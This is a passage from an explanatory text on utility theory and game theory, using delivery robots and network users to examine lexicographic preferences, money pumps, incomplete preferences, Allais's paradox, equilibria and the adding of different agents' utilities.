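where γ is a positive number that sets how much later rewards count. Since u₁ is minus the probability of a collision, 1 + u₁ is the probability that the rest of the trip is safe. Delivering a parcel worth 1 just before a stretch with a 10% collision risk therefore adds only 0.9. A collision is equally bad whatever the robot delivered beforehand, so the parcel counts only if the robot gets through safely.

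In an ordinary Markov decision process with discounting, where later steps count for less, some policy that never chooses at random is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for lexicographic agents, so the result doesn't depend on continuity. But their proof assumes that the agent discounts every number in its list. Their safety-first model does not discount the risk of a collision, so the proof does not cover it.

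### A large penalty instead

A designer might reply that one number is enough if the penalty for a collision is large. Suppose the utilities are 1 for on time, 0.9 for late and −1,000,000 for a collision. With a collision risk of q, the robot prefers the punctual route to a safe but late one when

$$(1 - q) - 1{,}000{,}000\,q > 0.9$$

which holds when q is below about one in ten million. The robot will therefore accept a collision risk of almost one in ten million to be on time. A fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a day at that risk should expect a collision about once every hundred days. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero.

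If a robot gives safety strict priority, punctuality will hardly ever affect its decisions, because every route on real streets carries some risk and two risks are almost never exactly equal. The robot would arrive an hour late to reduce its risk from ten in a billion to nine in a billion, and it would never leave the depot if waiting there were safer than any route.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the designer refuses any trade-off, which may be uncommon in practice. They add that a single number may be enough when the surroundings are known and fixed. For example, suppose the robot has a fixed list of routes, and any two unequal risks differ by at least one in a million. A penalty of 100,000 then reproduces strict priority exactly, because the safer route's lower risk is worth at least 0.1, and punctuality is never worth more than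 that.

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that breaking continuity is irrational. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second. Such a person would give up some fixed amount to remove a risk of death, however tiny, so someone else could collect that amount in return for almost nothing. The person does get a slightly better chance of survival, though. Gustafsson accepts that this is only "almost" exploitation, and that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could keep for free.

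A designer who wants punctuality to matter more often might make the robot treat two risks as equal when they differ by less than one in a million. The robot's preferences would then violate transitivity as well as continuity. Suppose route X is the slowest and has no risk, route Y is faster and has a risk of 0.6 in a million, and route Z is the fastest and has a risk of 1.2 in a million. The robot prefers Y to X and Z to Y because it ignores the small differences in risk, but it prefers X to Z because that difference is too large to ignore. Continuity still fails because the robot prefers the punctual lottery when the collision risk is below one in a million and prefers to be late otherwise, so it is never indifferent between them.

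### Paying to go round in a circle

Shoham and Leyton-Brown defend transitivity by showing how an agent with circular preferences loses money. Suppose it owns item 3, likes item 2 at least as much as item 3, and likes item 1 at least as much as item 2, but prefers item 3 to item 1. It would swap item 3 for item 2 and then item 2 for item 1, perhaps paying something each time, and would certainly pay to swap item 1 for item 3. The agent now has its original item and less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump.

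Gustafsson sets his version of the money pump in a university in 1955. A job candidate has an offer of a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. He prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars to the assistant one because he gains prestige for a small loss of pay, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges 20 dollars per swap, so after three swaps the candidate has his original offer back and is 60 dollars poorer.

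This only works on someone who does not look ahead. A candidate who knows about all three offers can see that taking the associate post will lead him to buy back the full professorship. He therefore stops at the assistant post, having paid 20 dollars for something he prefers to his original offer.

Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The dean first lets the candidate pay 20 dollars to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers. If he refuses, he can have the associate post for free. If he refuses that too, he can choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. He would choose the assistant post at the last step. Knowing this, he would accept the associate post at the second step. So he pays the 20 dollars at the first step, because he prefers the full professorship to the associate post even at that price. If he had refused every offer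 and kept his original contract, he would have paid nothing.

Money pumps can support two different conclusions. Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational, even if nobody ever meets such a dean. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, predicts that because agents with circular preferences lose resources, competition may over time select for agents that behave as if they were maximising something. This prediction depends on how often real agents meet traders who can find and exploit circular preferences.

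### An agent with two owners

Suppose a baker and a florist share a delivery robot that prefers one plan to another only when they both do. Their utilities are as follows.

| Plan | Baker | Florist |
|---|---|---|
| Bread first | 10 | 4 |
| Bread first, short delay | 9 | 3 |
| Bread first, long delay | 8 | 2 |
| Flowers first | 4 | 10 |
| Flowers first, short delay | 3 | 9 |
| Mixed round | 6 | 6 |

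The robot has no preference between bread first and flowers first, but it is not indifferent either. If it were indifferent, making one option slightly worse would make it prefer the other. But adding a short delay to the bread round does not make the robot prefer flowers first, because the baker still disagrees. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), calls this a preferential gap. He gives the example of someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still cannot choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

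No single utility function can represent the robot's preferences. If "no preference" means equal utility, bread first has the same utility as flowers first, and flowers first has the same utility as bread first with a short delay. Bread first would then have the same utility with or without the delay, but both owners prefer it without. *Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay about agents made of several parts, makes the same argument with pizza toppings.

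Two functions together do represent them. In general, if U is a set of utility functions, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

Robert Aumann studied utility without completeness in 1962. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences have a representation of this form if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity. A single function, such as the sum of the two owners' utilities, can match every preference the robot has, but it also ranks options that the robot leaves unranked. For example, the sum is 14 for the bread-first round and 12 for the mixed round, so it ranks the bread-first round higher even though the florist prefers the mixed one.

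Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" whether this idealisation is appropriate or even convenient. A common defence of completeness is that people must choose something in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) distinguishes theories of consistent choice from theories of what people like, and argues that a theory of likes would be strange if it left out indecision. Someone who cannot decide between the egg and the album may pick one arbitrarily, but her choice does not show that she ranks them equally.

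If the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between bread first and flowers first, each owner has an expected utility of 7. Both owners therefore prefer the coin toss to the mixed round, and so does the robot. But whichever way the coin lands, one owner would rather have the mixed round, so the robot prefers neither result to the mixed round. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) objects to preferences like this. Its principle of negative dominance rules out preferring one gamble to another if the agent prefers no possible result of the first to any possible result of the second. The paper proves that an agent whose preferences have gaps across a wide enough range of options cannot satisfy both negative dominance and independence.

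A related dispute concerns two plans for letting a coin decide the order. Under the first, heads means bread first and tails means flowers first. The second reverses this order and adds a short delay either way. Whichever way the coin lands, the robot has no preference between the two plans' results. But the first plan gives each owner an expected utility of 7, compared with 6 for the second, so the robot prefers the first. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* supports this preference, on the grounds that one should prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes.

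### Whether gaps lead to sure losses

A money pump for completeness starts with the robot planning to deliver bread first. A dispatcher offers flowers first, and the robot may accept because it has no preference between the two orders. The dispatcher then offers bread first with a short delay, and the robot may accept again. The robot now has a plan that both owners consider worse than the original. Thornley credits this example to the philosopher Ruth Chang. He points out that the robot's preferences allow these trades but don't require them.

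Gustafsson describes a series of offers that does trap a cautious agent. The robot again starts with bread first. The dispatcher makes four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Bread first with a short delay.
2. Bread first with a long delay.
3. Flowers first.
4. Flowers first with a short delay.

The robot might accept or refuse the fourth offer. A cautious robot therefore accepts the third offer, flowers first, because refusing could lead to delayed flowers, which are worse, but not to anything better. It might accept or refuse the second offer, since it has no preference between a long delay for the bread and flowers first. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to the long delay but not to anything better than the short one, so the robot accepts the short delay, even though refusing all four offers would have avoided any delay.

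Thornley replies that an agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a robot that has refused the flowers-first plan will not accept the same plan with a delay. It can therefore safely refuse all four offers and deliver the bread on time.

Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent passes up option A to reach a choice between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than A. The rule would make the agent act against its preferences if B was excluded for being worse than A, and C was worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A by transitivity, so the agent would not have passed up A.

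Gustafsson had considered a similar strategy, in which an agent sticks to a plan as long as it does not prefer to abandon it. He thinks rationality cannot require this. By the fourth offer, the robot can no longer get flowers first without a delay. Only the options it can still reach should matter, not the plan it refused, and it has no preference between those options.

This is a good answer if the question is what rationality requires, but Thornley asks whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. A designer can give a robot a memory and a rule for using it, and the robot will then avoid sure losses whether or not rationality requires the rule. Thornley's argument shows only that avoiding sure losses gives agents no reason to close gaps in their preferences. It does not show that training will produce agents with such gaps.

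Another possible answer is that the rule in effect completes the agent's preferences, since a robot that always refuses delayed flowers and keeps bread first seems to prefer bread first. But a robot that really preferred bread first would choose it over delayed flowers every time, while a robot with the rule could choose either if nobody had offered it flowers on time. As the robot turns down more options, though, the rule excludes more of its later options, and the robot may increasingly resemble an agent with complete preferences.

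*Why Not Subagents?* claims that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. A critic objects that the essay considers only a short-sighted rule, under which the agent compares each offer just with what it currently has. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among whole plans that are acceptable to it at the time. The rule is meant to keep the agent from ever accepting a sure loss or giving up a sure gain. One commenter replies that the agent's options still narrow, only now at the very first step. If so, the agent loses much of its freedom to go either way as soon as it has a plan, even though its preferences remain incomplete.

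Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms depend on completeness, so they fail if completeness does. This is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but Gustafsson's arguments against strictly circular preferences and against the best-known violation of independence do not assume completeness.

### Allais's two choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised that violation. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars.

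| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, safer option | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. No utility function over sums of money fits both answers. The first answer means that

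$$u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.89\,u(1\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

The second answer means that

$$0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m}) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) gives

$$0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m})$$

These results contradict each other, whatever numbers u assigns. Within each choice in the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options, so independence requires a person to ignore them. The remaining columns are identical in the two choices.

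Robots can break independence in a similar way. Suppose a robot must keep its collision risk at or below 1% and otherwise be as punctual as possible. Its fast route has a risk of 2% and its slow route has none, so it prefers the slow route. If there is a 50% chance that the customer cancels before the robot sets off, the fast route's overall risk falls to 1%, so the robot prefers that route instead. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both options has reversed its preference. Shakerinava and colleagues note that limits of this kind, which are common in engineering, violate both independence and continuity. Such limits can also make a random choice best. Without the cancellation, this robot does better to toss a fair coin between its routes than to always take the slow one, since the coin toss keeps the risk at 1% and makes it punctual about half the time.

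Including regret in the outcome can defend the common answers by making both of them maximise expected utility. Someone who draws ticket 1 after turning down a certain million gets nothing and knows that she threw away a fortune. In the second choice she would probably have got nothing anyway. If the utilities are 0 for getting nothing, 1 for one million and 1.5 for five million, the riskier option is better in the second choice, with an expected utility of 0.15 against 0.11. The certain million is better in the first choice if getting nothing with regret has a utility below −4.

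Such a defence needs a limit, because anyone could excuse any pattern of choices by describing the outcomes finely enough. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. He also thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, about an option that is no longer available. If that applies to regret over a lost million, it rules out this defence. But regret is unpleasant in itself, so someone who expects to feel it has a reason to avoid it.

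Gustafsson also constructs a money pump against the common answers. Suppose a person without such regret holds a gamble on a fair coin. Heads gives her the safer option from the second choice, and tails gives her the riskier option from the first. After the toss, a trader offers to exchange her option for the other one in the same choice, for 10 dollars. She accepts either way. But before the toss, her overall chances were 5% for five million, 50% for one million and 45% for nothing, and the exchanges don't change them. If the trader offers in advance to leave her alone for 5 dollars, she will pay, even though she could have refused every offer for free.

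Thornley's rule for agents with gaps would not help her, because to avoid paying she would have to refuse an exchange that she definitely prefers. The robot with two owners only had to refuse exchanges it had no preference for. Gustafsson thinks her refusal would be irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. Someone who thinks it can be rational to stick to a plan against one's present wishes will disagree.

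Daniel Ellsberg found a related pattern when people do not know the probabilities. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black for a 100-dollar prize, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow" for the same prize. The first preference suggests that they consider red more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, so his method cannot derive probabilities from them.

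### Equilibrium without a single number

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would prefer to change only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if each player maximises expected utility and can choose at random. Games between players who break an axiom may have too many equilibria or none.

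A game can have too many equilibria when its players have gaps in their preferences. Suppose two robots each serve their own baker and florist, and each robot must cross a river by the north or the south bridge. The north bridge is worth 2 to a robot's baker and 0 to its florist, and the south bridge is worth 0 to the baker and 2 to the florist. If both robots use the same bridge, every owner loses 1. Whatever the other robot does, the baker prefers the north bridge and the florist prefers the south. Because its owners always disagree, neither robot ever prefers to switch, so all four combinations are equilibria, including the two where both robots use the same bridge.

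If each robot added its owners' utilities with equal weights, the only stable combinations without random choices would be those with the robots on different bridges. In 1959, Lloyd Shapley used weights to find the equilibria of games with vector payoffs, in which each player receives several numbers instead of one. Any equilibrium with fixed positive weights is also an equilibrium for the original robots, because a change that both owners preferred would increase the weighted sum. So equilibria still exist, but the theory predicts much less unless someone chooses the weights.

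A game with lexicographic players may have no equilibrium. Suppose a robot can take a main road or a slower back road, and a thief who only wants to catch the robot waits on one of them. The robot minimises its risk of theft first and considers punctuality second. If the thief is more likely to be on the main road, the robot always takes the back road, so the thief should move there. If the thief is more likely to be on the back road, the robot always takes the main road, so the thief should move there instead. If both roads are equally likely, the risks are equal and the robot always takes the main road because it is faster, so the thief should always wait there.

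A large finite penalty for theft restores the equilibrium. With utilities of 1 for on time, 0.9 for late and −1,000,000 for theft, the robot takes each road half the time, and the thief chooses the main road with a probability of about 0.500000025. The excess over one half offsets the main road's advantage in speed, so the robot is indifferent between the roads. A lexicographic robot is never indifferent, because it will not accept any extra risk of theft to arrive sooner.

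Researchers who study multi-objective multiagent systems also ask at what point an agent should combine its several numbers into one. Suppose a safe trip on the main road is worth 1 to the baker and 0 to the florist, a safe trip on the back road is worth 0 to the baker and 1 to the florist, and a theft is worth 0 to both. The robot aims to please at least one owner, so it counts only the higher of the two numbers. If it does this for each trip and then averages, every safe trip is worth 1, and there is an equilibrium in which the robot and the thief each choose a road at random with equal chances.

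If the robot averages each owner's utility first and then takes the higher average, choosing a road at random is worse than always taking the same one. Against a thief who is equally likely to be on either road, always taking the same road gives one owner an average of 1/2, while choosing at random gives each owner only 1/4. The robot therefore always settles on one road, the thief moves there, and the game has no equilibrium.

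## Two network users and what changes when several agents maximise

Two agents can satisfy every axiom, maximise expected utility, and still both get a result they like less than another available one. Shoham and Leyton-Brown show this with an example in which two colleagues are the only people using the internet. Their computers send data under a set of rules called TCP. A correct version of TCP slows down when the network is congested, while a defective version keeps sending at full speed. If both colleagues use the correct version (C), each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both use the defective version (D), each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one uses D, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds.

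| | User 2 chooses C | User 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 chooses C | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| User 1 chooses D | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

In each cell, the first number is user 1's utility, which is minus her delay, and the second is user 2's.

User 1 doesn't know what user 2 will choose. If he chooses C, she gets 0 from D and −1 from C. If he chooses D, she gets −3 from D and −4 from C. D shortens her delay by 1 millisecond either way, so it is her better choice whatever she believes he will do. Game theorists call such an option dominant. User 2 is in the same position, so both choose D and wait 3 milliseconds, when they would have waited 1 if both had chosen C. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

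Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to use C doesn't change the payoffs. Playing a known number of rounds doesn't help either. In the last round both users will choose D whatever happened earlier, so neither has a reason to choose C in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the number of rounds is infinite or uncertain, C can be worthwhile, because a user who chooses D now may get lower payoffs later as a result.

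### Utility over joint actions

Each user's utility function now has the form

$$u_i : A_1 \times A_2 \to \mathbb{R}$$

where A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions open to the two users. The function assigns a number to each joint action, which is a combination of one action per agent. Shoham and Leyton-Brown acknowledge that they had earlier defined utility over outcomes, and that they are now assuming that the outcomes are the joint actions.

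This takes them further from Vidal's definition, in which utility covers only the states an agent can perceive. Suppose user 1 has a monitor that shows only whether her delay is above 2 milliseconds. Her delay is 0 or 1 if user 2 chooses C and 3 or 4 if he chooses D, so the reading depends only on his choice. A utility function over the two readings therefore gives her no reason to prefer D, although D is dominant under the function over joint actions. With an exact reading she could tell all four joint actions apart, because each gives her a different delay.

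### When the spacing of the numbers matters

In the protocol game, only the order of each user's four numbers matters. Replacing −4 with −5, for example, leaves D dominant. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, proves more generally that if players do not randomise, a combination of actions that is an equilibrium on one scale is also an equilibrium on any other scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

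Matching pennies is different, because its players have to randomise. Suppose player 1, who wants the coins to match, gets 2 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise. Player 2 gets 1 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1's expected utilities are

$$\text{heads: } 2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1, \qquad \text{tails: } -q + (1-q) = 1 - 2q$$

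In equilibrium these must be equal. If heads were better, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would then want to switch. Setting 3q − 1 equal to 1 − 2q gives q = 2/5.

If player 1 gets 3 for matching on heads instead of 2, her expected utility from heads becomes 4q − 1, and q falls to 1/3. She still likes matching on heads best, matching on tails next and a mismatch least, so her ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine how often player 2 will show heads.

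It may seem odd that a change in player 1's utility alters player 2's behaviour and not her own. She still shows heads half the time, because her probability has to keep player 2 indifferent and his payoffs are the same as before. His probability has to keep her indifferent, so he shows heads less often when she gains more from matching it. If a match on heads is better for her than a mismatch by h, and a match on tails is better by t, then

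$$q = \frac{t}{h + t}$$

This is 2/(3 + 2) in the first game and 2/(4 + 2) in the second. A positive affine transformation of her utilities multiplies h and t by the same number, so it doesn't change q.

Differences in money need not match differences in utility. Abramowitz discusses a bet that turns 100 dollars into 150 if a coin lands heads and into 60 if it lands tails, for an average of 105 dollars. Someone who makes many of these bets side by side, with a separate 100 dollars on each, can expect to gain about 5 dollars per bet. But someone who puts the whole pot into the next bet each time will almost certainly lose money in the long run, because one head and one tail turn 100 dollars into 90. Abramowitz assumes that players want their money to grow as fast as possible over time. Their utility is then the amount of money when they bet side by side, and the logarithm of that amount when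 they bet the whole pot each time.

For example, suppose the payoffs of 2, 1 and −1 in matching pennies are dollars, player 1 has 3 dollars, and the stakes rise and fall in proportion to her wealth. If her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth, player 2 plays heads in equilibrium with probability about 0.43 instead of 0.40. But this depends on the assumption about how her wealth grows, and Abramowitz sets personal risk tolerance aside.

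### Adding the utilities of different agents

A network operator might want the outcome with the highest total utility. In the original protocol game, this is CC (the first letter in the table is user 1's choice). But multiplying all of user 2's utilities by ten changes which outcome has the highest total.

| Joint action | Original utilities | Original total | Total after multiplying user 2's by ten |
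|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −1, −1 | −2 | −11 |
| CD | −4, 0 | −4 | −4 |
| DC | 0, −4 | −4 | −40 |
| DD | −3, −3 | −6 | −33 |

The new numbers represent the same preferences, and D is still dominant for both users. But the highest total is now at CD, where user 1 has a delay of 4 milliseconds and user 2 has none.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare the problem to receiving payments in several currencies without knowing the exchange rates. Ten units of one currency and three of another are better than nine and three at any exchange rate. Similarly, both users prefer CC to DD, so CC is better however anyone scales their utilities. Economists say that CC Pareto-dominates DD. But user 1 prefers CC to CD and user 2 prefers CD to CC, so choosing between those two outcomes requires an exchange rate between the users' utilities.

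The operator can add the two users' delays, since both are measured in milliseconds, but treating the sum as total utility assumes that a millisecond matters equally to both users. It probably doesn't if user 1 is backing up files overnight and user 2 is controlling a surgical instrument from another city.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls the extra assumption a comparison of utility differences. People with a spare concert ticket make such a comparison when they ask which friend would enjoy the concert most. Adding utilities does not require comparing levels, or who is better off overall. If the operator adds 100 to each of user 2's utilities, every total rises by 100 and the same outcome still has the highest total. An operator who wanted to help whichever user is worse off would need to compare levels.

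Harsanyi thinks people can make these comparisons, although they will sometimes be wrong. He supposes that a person's utility depends on their situation and psychological characteristics, through laws that are the same for everyone. User 1 can then estimate how much a delay bothers user 2 from user 2's situation, tastes, education and experience. Harsanyi admits that this may fail in unusual cases, such as judging whether admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it. The method also doesn't help with two programs whose utilities are numbers their designers typed in. A designer who wants to add those utilities has to choose an exchange rate, perhaps by asking how much the results matter to the people the programs serve.

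### What Harsanyi proved

Harsanyi also gave a reason for adding utilities. His 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins with the older idea that social welfare is a sum of utilities that people can measure and compare by intuition. Criticism from Pareto's followers had discredited that idea, and Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a function of economic and social variables whose form each person could choose according to their own values. Harsanyi found conditions that restrict this choice to weighted sums of utilities.

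Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives the conditions as follows:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, such as the network operator's, satisfies them too.
- If every individual ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, so does the overall ranking. If at least one of them also strictly prefers A, the overall ranking places A strictly higher.

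The overall ranking then has a utility function of the form

$$W(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(x), \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

where λᵢ is the weight on individual i's utility. Greaves writes the sum without weights and lets the choice of each person's scale do the same job.

To see why, suppose user 1 gets the same expected utility from lottery A as from lottery B, and so does user 2. Both users are indifferent, so by the third condition the operator is too. The operator's expected utility therefore depends only on the two users' expected utilities. Now suppose a fair coin decides between any two lotteries. Each user's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and by the second condition the same is true of the operator's. The same kind of averaging holds for every mixture, so the operator's expected utility must be a weighted sum of the users' expected utilities, plus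 a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights are positive because when one user prefers a lottery and the other is indifferent, the operator must prefer it too.

The theorem does not determine the weights. If user 1 has weight 1 and user 2 has weight k, CC has the highest weighted total when k is between 1/3 and 3. Above 3 the operator should choose CD, and below 1/3 it should choose DC. In another argument, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. This treats everyone equally, but the observer still has to compare being user 1 with being user 2.

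Some critics reject the second condition. Suppose the operator gives both users equal weight and can choose only between CD and DC. Each outcome has a total utility of −4, so tossing a coin between them is also worth −4, and the operator must be indifferent to the toss. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss would be fairer because it gives both people a chance. People who value equality of results can also reject the third condition. The coin toss gives each user an expected delay of 2 milliseconds, so both prefer it to a certain delay of 2.1 milliseconds each, but it always leaves one user with a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other with none.

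Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected on different grounds. Even if the overall good is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, they argued, nobody has shown that these utilities measure well-being, so the theorem doesn't support the utilitarian view that total well-being is what matters. Greaves replies that before decision theory, people could say that someone was better off in one situation than in another, but the meaning of "well-being" did not determine by how much, so Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to make it precise. If Greaves is right, the dispute is mostly about what a word meant. Either way, it doesn't help the operator much, because Greaves leaves aside comparisons between people.

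### Caring about the other user

Nothing so far requires user 1 to be indifferent to user 2's delay. Suppose she adds his utility to hers with a weight of w:

$$v_1 = u_1 + w\,u_2$$

Her new utilities are as follows.

| | User 2 chooses C | User 2 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 chooses C | −1 − w | −4 |
| User 1 chooses D | −4w | −3 − 3w |

If user 2 chooses C, user 1 does better with C when −1 − w > −4w, which means w > 1/3. If he chooses D, she does better with C when −4 > −3 − 3w, which again means w > 1/3. The two conditions match because her using D always cuts her delay by 1 millisecond and adds 3 to his. C is therefore dominant for her if she cares about his delays more than a third as much as about her own. If both users have weights above 1/3, both choose C and each wait 1 millisecond.

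The value 1/3 depends on how the two users' utility scales compare. If user 2's utilities are multiplied by ten, user 1 needs to put a weight of only 1/30 on them, while user 2 needs to put a weight of more than 10/3 on user 1's. A designer who gives every agent the same weight on the others' utilities therefore makes the same comparison between scales as an operator who adds the utilities up.

A designer can use such weights to build the cooperative systems of selfish agents that Vidal describes. The approach works best when one designer controls all the agents. For example, if only user 1 has a weight, say 1/2, she chooses C, user 2 chooses D, and she has a delay of 4 milliseconds. Switching to D would save her one millisecond but make him wait three more. She won't switch, because her new utility is −4 for the current result and −4.5 for DD.

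Two agents might also care about each other's satisfaction as a whole, including the part that comes from caring. User 1's utility would then depend on user 2's, which would depend on hers:

$$v_1 = u_1 + w\,v_2, \qquad v_2 = u_2 + w\,v_1$$

This looks circular, but substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$v_1 = \frac{u_1 + w\,u_2}{1 - w^2}$$

For any w between 0 and 1, this is the earlier function multiplied by a positive number, so user 1's preferences are unchanged.

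### Preferences that depend on what others want

A fixed weight makes user 1 equally considerate whatever user 2 wants. But many people would put up with a delay for a colleague who wants everyone to use the correct version, and not for one who hopes to be the only one using the defective version.

Stirling argues in *Conditional Game Theory* that standard game theory handles such cases badly. Its utilities are what he calls categorical: each agent has a complete ranking before the game begins, and other agents' wishes can't alter it. Behavioural economists add terms for fairness or loss aversion, but the utilities remain categorical. Stirling also argues that a weighted sum of utilities suits only agents whose preferences do not depend on each other. He thinks this matters particularly in engineering, because an engineer's model determines what the machines do, whereas a social scientist's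 model only approximates behaviour that already exists.

Stirling's alternative is a conditional utility, which ranks joint actions given a hypothesis about what other agents most want. In his example, three people buy a car together. The first chooses between a convertible and a sedan, the second between a domestic and a foreign make, and the third between red and green. If the first buyer most wants a domestic convertible, the second gives a foreign make a utility of 0.7 and a domestic one 0.3. If the first most wants a domestic sedan, the second gives a foreign make 0.4 and a domestic one 0.6.

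Stirling scales each set of utilities so that none is negative and they add up to 1. He then multiplies them as if they were conditional probabilities, which gives the group's value for each car. The green domestic convertible comes first with 0.207, ahead of the red foreign sedan with 0.192.

These values depend on how each buyer's utilities are scaled, as well as on the buyers' preferences. If the car is a domestic convertible, the third buyer gives green 0.9 and red 0.1. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 is a positive affine transformation, so nobody's preferences change, and the numbers still add up to 1. But the value of the green domestic convertible falls to 0.138, and the red foreign sedan becomes the group's best car. Multiplying utilities therefore doesn't avoid the problem of comparing different people's scales.

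Conditional utilities can also require many more numbers than categorical ones. If every buyer cares about every feature, the example needs 8 + 64 + 512 = 584, compared with 24 for three categorical utilities over eight cars. Stirling reduces this to 20 by assuming that each buyer cares about only some of the features. He also assumes that influence is never circular, so his model excludes two network users who each want to use the correct version only if the other does. This is probably the most natural case.

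Someone who wants to keep ordinary utility functions can instead put user 2's wishes into the outcome. Suppose user 1 gives his delays a weight of 1/2 if he wants everyone to use C, and no weight if he wants to be the only one using D. In the first case, choosing C is better for her than D by 1/2, because it costs her 1 and saves him 3. In the second case it is worse by 1. If p is her probability that he wants everyone to use C, then C has the higher expected utility when

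$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p - (1 - p) > 0$$

which means that p is above 2/3. Her utility function is fixed, but it covers combinations of a joint action and a wish. Stirling's complaint therefore counts against defining outcomes as joint actions more than against von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. The cost is a longer list of outcomes, as it was when regret became part of an outcome.

### Two ways to model other agents

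When agents act repeatedly, a designer also has to decide how one agent's model of the world should represent the others. Vidal describes two ways to do this in a Markov decision process. The easier way is to treat the other agents as part of the environment and include their effects in the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′). The second is to make the next state depend on every agent's action, so the probabilities become T(s, **a**, s′), where **a** lists one action for each agent.

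If user 2 chooses action b in state s with probability π(b | s), the two are related by

$$T_1(s, a, s') = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\; T\big(s, (a, b), s'\big)$$

The left side is what user 1 sees if she treats user 2 as part of the environment. It stays fixed as long as his policy π, his rule for choosing actions, stays fixed.

Suppose user 2 always copies the version that user 1 used the day before. If her state includes what she did yesterday, she can predict his behaviour and treat him as part of the environment. Using D reduces her delay by 1 millisecond today but increases it by 3 milliseconds tomorrow, because he will then use D. If she gives tomorrow's delays more than a third of the weight she gives today's, she should always use C.

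User 1 gets the wrong answer if she leaves yesterday's choice out of the state. Suppose she records only that user 2 has used C on 80% of days. C then seems to give her an average delay of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 milliseconds, and D seems to give her 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 milliseconds. She switches to D, user 2 copies her the next day, and her delay is 3 milliseconds from then on.

A larger state does not solve the problem if user 2's policy changes. Vidal says this happens when agents learn or when their users give them new instructions, and that such agents are very common. The transition probabilities of a Markov decision process must be fixed, so the first method fails for these agents.

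Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, describe the problems this causes for agents that learn by trial and error. If user 1's delay falls after she changes a setting, she can't tell whether her change or one by user 2 caused it. Many learning programs also store past experience and train on it repeatedly, but this experience goes out of date when the other agents change. The mathematical guarantees that a single learner will settle on a good policy no longer apply. Yang and Wang add that agents which ignore each other sometimes perform surprisingly well in practice.

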